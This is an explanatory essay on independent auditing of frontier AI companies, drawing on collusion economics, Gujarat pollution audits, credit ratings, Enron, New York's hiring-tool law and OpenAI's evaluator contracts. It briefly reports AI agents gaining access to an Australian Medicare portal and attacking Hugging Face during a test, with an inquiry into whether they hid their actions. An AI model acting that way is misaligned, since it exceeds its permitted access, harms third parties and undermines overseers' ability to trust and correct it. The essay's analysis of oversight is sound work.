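Delay in reporting an incident can do harm even if the eventual report is complete. OpenAI learned that one of its agents, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, but it told the Australian government only later. A company needs some time to establish what happened, but it can warn the people affected before it finishes investigating. Until it warns them, they can't check what the agent saw or secure the portal.

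METR has counted 44 incidents involving AI agents. The count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and METR heard about, so the true number may be much higher. The company that made the agent isn't always the first to notice. Hugging Face disclosed a July 2026 attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The incident count is also a poor way to compare companies, because one that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that monitors them little. In the pilot, Anthropic argued partly from the absence of concerning incidents, and METR replied that the argument would be more convincing if the company put more effort into finding and recording them.

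### Companies that admit no reviewers

We can't infer from these three reviews how reliable self-reports are in general. One organisation reviewed one company, and two of the reviews concern the same model. Even if a third of all risk reports reached a wrong conclusion, three reports picked at random would all be right about 30% of the time.

Anthropic invited METR to review its reports, so they weren't picked at random, and it supplied most of the private evidence. It could have vetoed publication of the March and May reviews but didn't. METR made only one change, rephrasing a minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. As long as companies have a veto, the public can't know whether one has used it to block a less favourable review. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a review.

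A company that expects an embarrassing review also has less reason to ask for one. Companies that allow outside review may therefore write more reliable reports than those that don't, so Anthropic's record doesn't show whether the other companies' reports are accurate. A company might keep reviewers out because it has something to hide, wants to protect trade secrets or doesn't want to spend the time.

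METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR began in February 2026 to examine the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. This is a wider sample, but all four companies volunteered.

A company that has welcomed outside reviewers may not ask for them every time. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the report but hadn't. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk and disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters.

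## How collusion between auditor and audited arises

METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, but many auditors depend on money or work from the companies they examine. Economists have studied when such an auditor will keep quiet about a problem. Much of this work builds on Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), which models an organisation as an owner, a manager who runs the business and a supervisor who watches the manager for the owner.

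### An owner, a manager and a supervisor

The manager knows more about the business than the owner. When conditions are good, the manager can meet a profit target with little effort, then claim that conditions were bad and collect the pay for hard work. Economists call this gain an information rent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the true conditions and sometimes finds nothing. In this model, the supervisor can't forge proof but can hide it and report finding nothing. A manager who wants to conceal good conditions may therefore share the gain with a supervisor who stays silent.

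In an AI company, the owner might be the board, the manager the head of a product division, and the supervisor an auditor. The information rent is then whatever the manager gains by hiding a defect in a model, such as a bonus for launching on time.

The owner can keep the supervisor honest by paying at least as much for a damaging report as the manager's bribe for silence would be worth to the supervisor. *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) calculates this amount. Secret payments are hard to arrange, so they lose part of their value before they reach the supervisor. If hiding the truth is worth G to the manager, and a share k of any payment benefits the supervisor, the largest possible bribe is worth k × G to the supervisor, and the owner has to pay at least that much.

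The owner can also reduce the temptation itself. In Suzuki's model, the owner asks for less output when the manager reports bad conditions, which makes it less profitable to report good conditions as bad. The business then produces less than it could, but hiring a supervisor reduces this loss if the owner can commit to the contract in advance. An AI company could do something similar by tying less of its managers' pay to launch dates, though they might then put in less effort.

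### When silence stops paying

Besides offering rewards, the owner can keep an auditor honest by sending a second auditor to check the first. Suppose hiding a defect is worth $100,000 to a manager. The manager would pay the first auditor up to that amount to keep quiet, but half of any payment is lost in transfer, perhaps because the manager has to disguise it as consulting work. The first auditor earns $10,000 for reporting the defect, and loses $200,000 if the second auditor reveals that the first kept quiet. For now, assume that the second auditor is honest and always finds the defect.

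Let q be the chance of a second audit.

1. Reporting the defect is worth 10 to the auditor.
2. Silence is worth 50 from the bribe, minus an average loss of 200 × q.
3. Silence therefore stops paying when 50 − 200q is no more than 10, which happens once q reaches 20%.

More generally, the auditor does at least as well by reporting when q ≥ (k × G − R) / L, where R is the reward for reporting and L is the loss from exposure. Each row of the table changes only one number.

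| Change | Chance of a second audit needed | What it could mean in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | The original example |
| Hiding the defect is worth 200 | 45% | Managers have bigger bonuses riding on the launch |
| Only a fifth of the payment is lost | 35% | The manager can offer something easy to hand over, such as more audit work |
| Reporting earns 30 | 10% | The board pays a larger bonus for confirmed problems |
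| Exposure costs 400 | 10% | The auditor would lose a licence as well as a client |
| Exposure costs 50 | 80% | The auditor could easily find another job |
| The second auditor finds the defect half the time | 40% | The company gives outsiders poor access |

If hiding the defect were worth more than 420, even a guaranteed second audit wouldn't be enough. This is worrying for frontier AI, because a delayed launch could cost a company far more than an individual auditor can lose. Managers may also have personal reasons to keep a project alive. Pagano and Immordino (2008), in *Corporate Fraud, Governance and Auditing*, model managers who enjoy building an empire. Such managers may misreport information, and even bribe auditors, to keep a business open when closing it would be better for shareholders.

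In the example, the manager keeps the bonus of 100 even after the defect is discovered. If the company took the bonus back, the manager would offer a smaller bribe, and a 16% chance of a second audit would be enough. A company can therefore make its auditors harder to corrupt by changing how it pays the people they audit.

A reward of 50 for reporting would make second audits unnecessary, but it would also give auditors a reason to exaggerate. In Tirole's model, the supervisor can't exaggerate because evidence can't be forged. But AI auditors often have to judge ambiguous results, such as whether five high scores in the novice experiment reflect a dangerous ability or only a few talented volunteers, and a large bonus for finding danger could bias that judgement.

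The example also assumes that the auditor has already found the defect. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the supervisor takes money to stop looking. An AI auditor might do this by never asking for the individual marks in the novice experiment. A second auditor could still discover the high scorers, but would find no hidden report proving that the first had known about them. The first auditor could plead a lack of time and might lose only 50. The owner would then need a second audit 80% of the time, as the table shows.

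### Cheap insiders and honest outsiders

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) examines how shareholders should combine internal and external auditors. In the model, shareholders use reports from imperfect audits to set the terms of a contract with a manager who knows more than they do. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money but never collude.

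They show that the shareholders' best contract may include random external audits. If an external audit in the earlier example costs 30, auditing one model in five would cost an average of 6 per model, and the internal auditor would still have nothing to gain from staying silent. The owner could save more by limiting external audits to models that the internal auditor has passed, since a manager wouldn't pay for a damaging report.

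This is a reason to use both internal and external audits. Internal auditors can examine everything, and the threat of an external audit gives them a reason to report what they find. But this works only if the manager doesn't know in advance which models the external auditors will choose. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports didn't work like this, because Anthropic invited them. The extra assessments that an official could order under the FRONTIER Act would come closer.

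The 1993 paper by Kofman and Lawarrée also finds that the harshest possible punishment isn't the best one for shareholders, even when auditing is free. Auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose from a bad report, but a manager who faces a harsher punishment will also pay a larger bribe to avoid it. In the numerical example, adding a fine of 100 for a reported defect would make the auditor's silence worth 200 to the manager, so the chance of a second audit would have to rise from 20% to 45%. A legislature that raises fines on AI companies may therefore also need to order more checks on their auditors.

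These results are mathematical proofs, so they hold wherever their assumptions do. One assumption is that external auditors are honest, so the paper can't be evidence that real ones are. Another is that the owner wants the truth. That is plausible when a manager is cheating the shareholders, but less so when an AI model endangers people outside the company, because the board and shareholders may then gain from silence as much as the manager does. In that case, the "owner" in the proofs has to be the public, and a regulator rather than the board should decide when to send a second auditor.

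Whoever orders the external audits must also be willing to keep paying for them. If the threat of an external audit works, the internal auditors report honestly and the external auditors find nothing new. The owner is then tempted to save money by cancelling the external audits, and once the internal auditors realise this, the threat no longer works. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) show that when an owner can't commit to auditing in advance, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be completely useless, even if the penalties for fraud are very stiff. For AI companies, this is a reason to write a minimum number of random audits into a law or a long-term contract. Otherwise, a regulator with a tight budget might stop ordering them after a few years without new findings.

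### When outsiders can be bribed too

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) assumes that any auditor might take a bribe. The owner can make two auditors watch each other, which avoids an endless chain in which a third auditor watches the second, a fourth watches the third, and so on.

Suppose hiding the defect is again worth 100, but bribes now reach the auditors in full. The owner sends two auditors at the same time and keeps them apart. If their reports disagree, the honest one can produce the evidence and earns a reward of 85, while the liar receives a punishment of 220. The manager can offer each auditor 50.

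| | The other auditor is honest | The other auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0 | 85 |
| Take the bribe and lie | −170 | 50 |

Each auditor does better by being honest, whatever the other does. Both would be better off if they both took the bribe, but neither can trust the other to take it.

Two auditors cost twice as much as one, so the owner might prefer to send the second only after some of the clean reports. In the first example, where the second auditor was honest, a harsher punishment made up for the less frequent checks. Kofman and Lawarrée show that it may not when the second auditor can also be bribed. If each auditor expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects to be punished, so the size of the punishment makes no difference.

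Suppose the owner sends a second auditor after half of all clean reports, and nobody tells the auditors whether they are first or second. An auditor who expects everyone to collude has a one-in-three chance of being second. Refusing the bribe would earn the auditor 85 a third of the time, or about 28 on average. The manager can afford bribes of up to 67, so collusion pays for everyone involved.

The owner can break this arrangement by sometimes telling the second auditor that they are second. That auditor then knows that the first one lied, because an honest report would have ended the auditing, and can collect the 85 for certain. The manager doesn't know which auditors have been told. If the owner tells half of the second auditors, an auditor who doesn't know their position will want a bribe of at least 61 to cover the risk of punishment. The manager can afford only 60, because they may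 now pay a bribe and still be exposed.

This solution would be hard to use in frontier AI. It requires that the two auditors not communicate, which Kofman and Lawarrée think is reasonable when the owner has a very large pool of auditors to choose from. They acknowledge that collusion becomes more likely when the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Only a few organisations can audit frontier models, many of their staff know one another, and they'd probably meet again at the next audit. An auditor could expose a colleague this year and expect the same treatment next year, or the two could agree not to report each other.

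The idea might work better inside a large company. Kofman and Lawarrée's example is the US tax authority, which couldn't easily bring in outsiders to investigate its staff because tax returns are confidential. An AI company with similar worries about its secrets could give the same test records to two internal teams that don't know about each other. However, the board would have to run the scheme and want to know what the teams found.

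Some auditors are honest, but an owner may not know which ones. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), the owner therefore has to reward honest and dishonest auditors alike for refusing bribes. If most auditors are honest, it might be cheaper to pay no rewards and accept that a few will cheat. An owner who loses some profit to fraud could reasonably make that choice, but it is harder to justify for a regulator worried about catastrophe, since one corrupt auditor might pass the most dangerous model.

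### Collusion without bribes

An internal auditor who owns shares in the AI company can have a financial reason not to write a damaging report, even without being bribed. Suppose the auditor owns $2 million of shares, and the report would delay a launch and lower the share price by 5%. Writing it would cost the auditor $100,000. Because the auditor already holds the shares, no value is lost in transferring a payment.

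The prospect of promotion can have the same effect. An auditor who hopes to run a larger department will notice whether the people who delayed earlier launches were promoted. This effect can arise without any manager promising anything, even if the company sincerely believes that it rewards frankness.

The prospect of next year's audit or other work from the same client can influence an outside firm as a bribe would. Accenture, for example, has commercial ties with Anthropic. Individual auditors might also soften a report to impress a possible employer, even if their firm would lose nothing by being frank.

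Friendship can also lead to collusion, but it is harder to include in the formula. An auditor who has spent six months beside a safety team knows how hard the team worked, and may not want to report that it changed its pass mark after seeing the results. Paying the auditor from a public fund wouldn't remove this reluctance, but rotating auditors might.

None of these arrangements leaves a suspicious payment for an investigator to find. The first auditor may have softened the report without meaning to, and even if it was deliberate, a second auditor who discovered that the report was too mild would struggle to show intent.

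*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2006) argues that financial auditors who depend on a client gradually come to see doubtful accounts in the client's favour, while still feeling independent. The paper calls this process "moral seduction". An auditor of AI models might similarly accept a generous reading of one borderline test result, then find it awkward to object to a similar result in the next model, because that would mean admitting the earlier judgement was wrong. After several models, the auditor may accept results that would have been alarming at the start.

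If Moore and colleagues are right, threats of punishment will be much less effective than the economic models predict. The auditor in those models weighs a bribe against the risk of exposure. Auditors who sincerely believe their own reports don't think they have lied, so a larger fine gives them little reason to change what they report. Removing the auditor's stake in the result would work better.

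*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) presents a theory supported by psychological research. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half of the auditors imagined that the company under examination had hired them, and the other half imagined that a company doing business with it had hired them. Those in the first group were on average 30% more likely to conclude that the accounts followed the rules.

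The participants in the experiment were not paid by their imaginary clients, so imagining themselves on one side seems to have been enough to shift their judgement. A real fee might shift it further, but real auditors also have reputations to protect and colleagues who check their work. Field evidence on paid auditors is a better guide to the net effect of these pressures. The experiment also concerned financial accounts, so applying its findings to AI audits is an inference.

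The inference seems reasonable, because bias depends on ambiguity and AI audits have plenty of it. Accountants work from detailed rules built up over decades, but an auditor of the novice experiment would have few agreed standards for deciding whether a 3-point gap matters, whether one afternoon was long enough or how much weight to give the five high scorers. An auditor who wanted to stay on good terms with the company could decide each question in its favour without feeling dishonest.

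Auditors can reduce this room for bias by making some decisions before they know which answer would please the company. They could set the pass mark before anyone sees the scores, and have the experts grade the volunteers' plans without knowing who used the model. These precautions wouldn't help with the choice of what to test, because auditors usually have to make that choice knowing whose model it is.

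## How auditors paid by the audited party have performed

Models of collusion predict when an auditor gains by softening a finding, but not how often real auditors do it. To measure that, someone else has to examine the same thing as the auditor and compare the results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a comparison for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. It also tests what happens when a factory no longer chooses and pays its auditor.

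### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and send their report to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

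The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports and cut off the water and electricity of factories that didn't submit an audit.

But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use against polluters and gave most of them only a cursory review.

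The experiment covered all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. Most were textile plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the existing one.

| Change | Normal system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The factory chooses its auditor | The researchers assign an auditor at random, and the factory must accept it |
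| Central payment | The factory pays a price it negotiates | A central fund pays a flat fee of 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | Hardly anyone checks the auditor | Staff from independent engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings, without warning |
| Accuracy pay, second year only | None | The fee varies from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well an auditor's readings match the repeats |

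Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the normal system. The auditors there didn't know this might happen, so the researchers could see how auditors behaved when they expected no checks.

These auditors reported airborne particles above the legal limit at only 7% of the factories, but the repeat measurements were above it at 59%. The auditors' figures were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) in 73% of cases, compared with 19% for the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention. The auditors even overstated the pollution of some very clean factories, perhaps because inventing a passing figure was cheaper than measuring.

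Across all pollutants, about 56% of the repeat measurements met the legal standard, but auditors under the normal system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often. The new system cut this false reporting by 23 points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so each firm could be compared with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new system, so the difference was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest auditors. These firms were evidently able to report honestly and did so more often when they no longer lost clients for it.

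The new system also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at factories under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The effect is partly due to a few extremely dirty factories and falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

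The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made nearly all of the reductions. Threats of closure and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70% of the board's actions when its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when pollution was less than 50% above the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have reduced pollution only where factories expected the board to act on them.

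Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They caution that the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

### Why no single change gets the credit

Each factory in the experiment got either all of the changes or none of them. The sample was too small to test them separately, so we can't tell how much, if anything, central payment would have achieved alone.

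Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. If a central fund had paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories could have continued to pick lenient ones. If the researchers had assigned auditors but kept the old price, many auditors couldn't have afforded to take the measurements. With repeat measurements alone, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in clients. With higher fees alone, auditors could have kept the extra money, or shared it with the factory, without changing their reports.

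The evidence on two of the changes is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the normal system. We would expect this if the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the rise. Auditors working under the normal system also reported more accurately if one of their factories had recently had a repeat measurement, perhaps because they realised that someone could check them there too.

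The Gujarat experiment only partly supports the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie want for AI assessors. The fund would choose and pay assessors centrally, as in Gujarat. They also call for checks such as the "four-eyes principle", under which at least two people must approve a piece of work. But a second person who reads the first one's report isn't taking a new measurement, which was part of the Gujarat reform.

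It also lasted just two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these grades, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, two similar agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

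*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain the rise, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

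Jiang and colleagues found the increase in ratings only among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, for which S&P had more reason to be generous. The better ratings saved issuers about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

A higher rating can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that a company may share more private information with an agency it has hired. In its data, optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, and those agencies improved at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid. So S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned something good about the borrower. An AI company might similarly be more open with an auditor it has chosen, which would be an advantage of auditee-pays.

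To choose between these explanations, we need cases where an agency has a reason to be lenient but no extra information. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. An agency that downgrades such a borrower costs its own client money. Walt Disney, for example, had a $2.25 billion credit facility on which a downgrade from A to A- would have cost it up to about $225,000 a year.

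Agencies were less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client more. An increase of one standard deviation in that cost reduced the chance of a downgrade in any quarter from roughly 2.6% to 1.9%. The effect was stronger for clients likely to be more profitable for the agency. It also appeared after a crash in commodity prices, when borrowers in the affected industries could hardly hide their difficulties. Borrowers facing expensive downgrades didn't do better than others afterwards, so the agencies probably weren't acting on good news that only they had heard.

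This favours leniency as the explanation, at least for these loans, but it doesn't show that investor-paid ratings are always better. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. An agency's methods and staff may matter as much as who pays it.

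Issuers can also get generous ratings by choosing among agencies, without influencing any of them. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimates each agency's usual bias towards a particular company and finds that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from agencies biased in the company's favour. The pattern is strongest for bonds with only one rating. Issuers also often delay a less favourable rating until they have sold the bond.

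AI companies that choose their own auditors could likewise hire whichever one sincerely takes the most favourable view of a borderline model. Assigning auditors at random would prevent this, but rules against conflicts of interest wouldn't.

### Enron and the research on audit fees

Enron is the usual example of what can go wrong when a company pays its auditor. In 2000 it paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002), another $27 million for consulting. At a meeting in February 2001, Andersen staff discussed the conflicts of interest that Enron's chief financial officer had, since he was also earning money from an outside partnership. According to Fox News (2015), they estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, decided that they could manage the risks and kept the client.

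The fees gave Andersen a strong incentive to avoid confronting its client, but that doesn't prove they swayed the audit. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times in January 2002 that there wasn't enough information to say whether the fees had influenced Andersen's judgement. In July, the Congressional Research Service (2002) still treated it as an open question whether the consulting work had compromised Andersen's independence. Auditors can also miss a fraud because they are careless or because the client deceives them.

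Even if the fees did sway Andersen, we can't infer from one scandal how often fees sway auditors. Enron is well known because it collapsed. Ordinary audits that went well get little attention, and softened reports at companies that survived may have gone unnoticed, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the scandal suggests.

*Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) examined how often about 1,000 large companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. After allowing for differences such as size and industry, it found no evidence that Andersen's clients had to make corrections more often than clients of other large audit firms. That could mean that Andersen was usually as careful as its rivals, or that its rivals had similar problems.

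Studies of whether larger fees make auditors more lenient have produced mixed results. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought more consulting and other non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who earned higher fees were no less likely to warn that a troubled company might not survive.

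The studies measured different things, so both results could be right. An auditor might let a client overstate its profits slightly but still refuse to hide an approaching bankruptcy, which would soon become public. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam suggest that auditors stay honest because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

Clients paid all the auditors in both studies, so the researchers could compare larger fees with smaller ones but could not test what would happen if someone else paid. They also had no independent measurement of each company's true accounts, whereas Duflo and colleagues had one for pollution.

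The evidence from credit ratings is less encouraging about reputation and legal penalties. Moody's, S&P and Fitch do at least 95% of the world's corporate bond rating, according to Penn State. Such large agencies have valuable reputations to protect, yet Herpfer and Maturana found that they were lenient towards paying clients. Moody's and S&P later reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage investments and promised to protect the quality of their ratings, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements made the agencies less lenient on the loans in the study.

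Duflo and colleagues expect auditors to care more about their reputations in a market with few audit firms, but think recent American history shows that concern for reputation isn't enough without a regulator watching. Frontier AI also has few auditors, and many of them haven't yet had time to build a reputation.

### New York's bias audits for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is an early law requiring outside audits of AI. Employers can't use software covered by the law to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer or the software's maker normally chooses and pays the auditor.

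The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The audit needn't cover discrimination by age or disability, or check whether the tool picks good employees. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

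Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, for example if the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. An employer can conclude that its managers make the real decisions and that it therefore doesn't need an audit. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't see how the managers use the score.

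Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices telling applicants about the software from 13. We can't conclude that the others broke the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

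The city's enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one possible violation, and his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 that it had missed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

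The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

This record doesn't show that paid auditors falsified their results, because nobody retested the same hiring tools to check, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat. The main problem was that employers could avoid hiring an auditor at all. The Illinois law on frontier AI should be harder to evade in this way, because there are only a few large developers and they are well known. A developer could still try to keep a particular system out of the audit.

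### What carries over to frontier AI

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently when their incentives changed. Training more AI auditors, or hiring more honest ones, may therefore achieve little if audited companies can still reward lenient auditors. If a regulator assigns the auditors, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as an auditor of an AI company would.

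The experiment also depended on a regulator prepared to punish the worst polluters. Honest reports about AI models would probably achieve little without someone equally willing to act on them.

Other conditions in Gujarat were more favourable than in frontier AI. The law set a numerical limit for each pollutant that readings could be checked against, whereas there is no agreed limit on how much help an AI model may give someone trying to make a bioweapon. Random assignment was also practical because 42 audit firms were available in the first year. If there were only three AI auditors, a company would have a good chance of getting its favourite even in a lottery.

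The most important difference is that nobody can cheaply repeat most of the measurements that matter in an AI audit. In Gujarat, someone from an engineering college could return to the same chimney a few days later, take another sample with the same kind of equipment and have a laboratory analyse it. Collecting and analysing the samples for a year's audit cost around $400. A discrepancy at one factory might be an accident, but an auditor whose readings were too low at many factories was probably cheating.

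Repeating the novice experiment would mean recruiting another 80 volunteers and paying experts to mark their plans, and the results might still be hard to interpret. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between the groups would typically differ by about 5 points between two honest runs, just because they used different volunteers. A gap of 3 points in the first run and 8 in the second therefore wouldn't prove that anyone had softened the first result.

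A regulator would also have far fewer chances to catch a dishonest AI auditor. If each visit has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who makes 15 visits has only about a 4% chance of never being checked, while one who examines a single AI model a year has an 80% chance of going unchecked that year. To create the same threat, the regulator would have to repeat nearly every audit of a frontier model, and each repeat would cost much more.

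*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audits in nine industries and found that governments tend to do more of the work themselves where risks are high and claims are expensive to verify. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors could handle governance, security and black-box tests under public supervision. The paper estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. But its comparison doesn't measure how well the auditors in each industry perform.

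Some parts of an AI audit take little work to repeat. A second auditor could put the same questions to a saved copy of the model, or ask new experts to mark the original volunteers' plans without seeing the first marks. This would expose an auditor who had invented scores or marked too generously, but not one who had chosen an easy test, since the second auditor would be using the same test.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes the thing being inspected and sees whether the inspector reports the change. An AI regulator could do this by giving an auditor a model with a hidden fault, such as a safeguard that fails when a request contains a certain phrase. The regulator would know about the fault, so it could check the auditor without repeating the whole audit. But it would need the company's help to prepare the model,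 and someone there might warn the auditor.

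## How freely outside evaluators work inside AI companies

An AI company owns nearly everything that outside evaluators examine there, including the unreleased models, the test records and the computers that hold them. The company can therefore set the terms of their work, usually in private contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the contracts that OpenAI's evaluators sign.

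### What OpenAI's contracts let evaluators publish

The excerpts seem to come from at least two kinds of agreement, since some call the evaluator a "Supplier" and another mentions a "Researcher". Under the supplier terms, confidential information includes the terms of the contract, the evaluator's own work product, everything an unreleased model produces during testing, and what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology. Evaluators may use their work in non-commercial research, but need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything.

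Suppose an outside evaluator ran the novice experiment under these terms and found the five high scorers.

| What the evaluator wants to report | Supplier terms | Researcher terms |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model helps some novices | Confidential with no end date, unless OpenAI permits publication in writing | Confidential for two years, or longer if it is a trade secret, unless OpenAI approves publication |
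| A model already on sale helps some novices | The evaluator still needs written approval | Not confidential if it appears in non-commercial research |
| OpenAI gave too little access for a fair test | The contract's terms are confidential, so the evaluator may be unable to explain the problem | The excerpt doesn't settle this |

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. An evaluator could pass a review limited to those grounds by correcting errors and removing confidential information. But the contract excerpts don't limit OpenAI to those grounds or set a deadline for its answer. OpenAI could refuse permission because a finding was embarrassing, or take so long to reply that a newer model had replaced the one in the report. The full contracts may contain protections that the excerpts leave out.

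OpenAI has approved critical work in the past, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after its review. These reports show that evaluators can publish under such terms, but not how often OpenAI has refused, because an evaluator bound to secrecy can't easily announce a refusal.

OpenAI was more open about disagreements when it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. Outside reviewers examined how the company had estimated the worst that someone could do by training the model further. OpenAI then disclosed which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

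OpenAI offers all of its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, and some decline it. It says that compensation never depends on the results, though it can still give the next contract to someone else.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behavior. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, who joined under a contract with METR.

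Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out to answer seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI asked for one of these questions, whether the cybersecurity test itself had contributed to the behaviour. By agreement, the investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had handled its own investigation. OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the agents' records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

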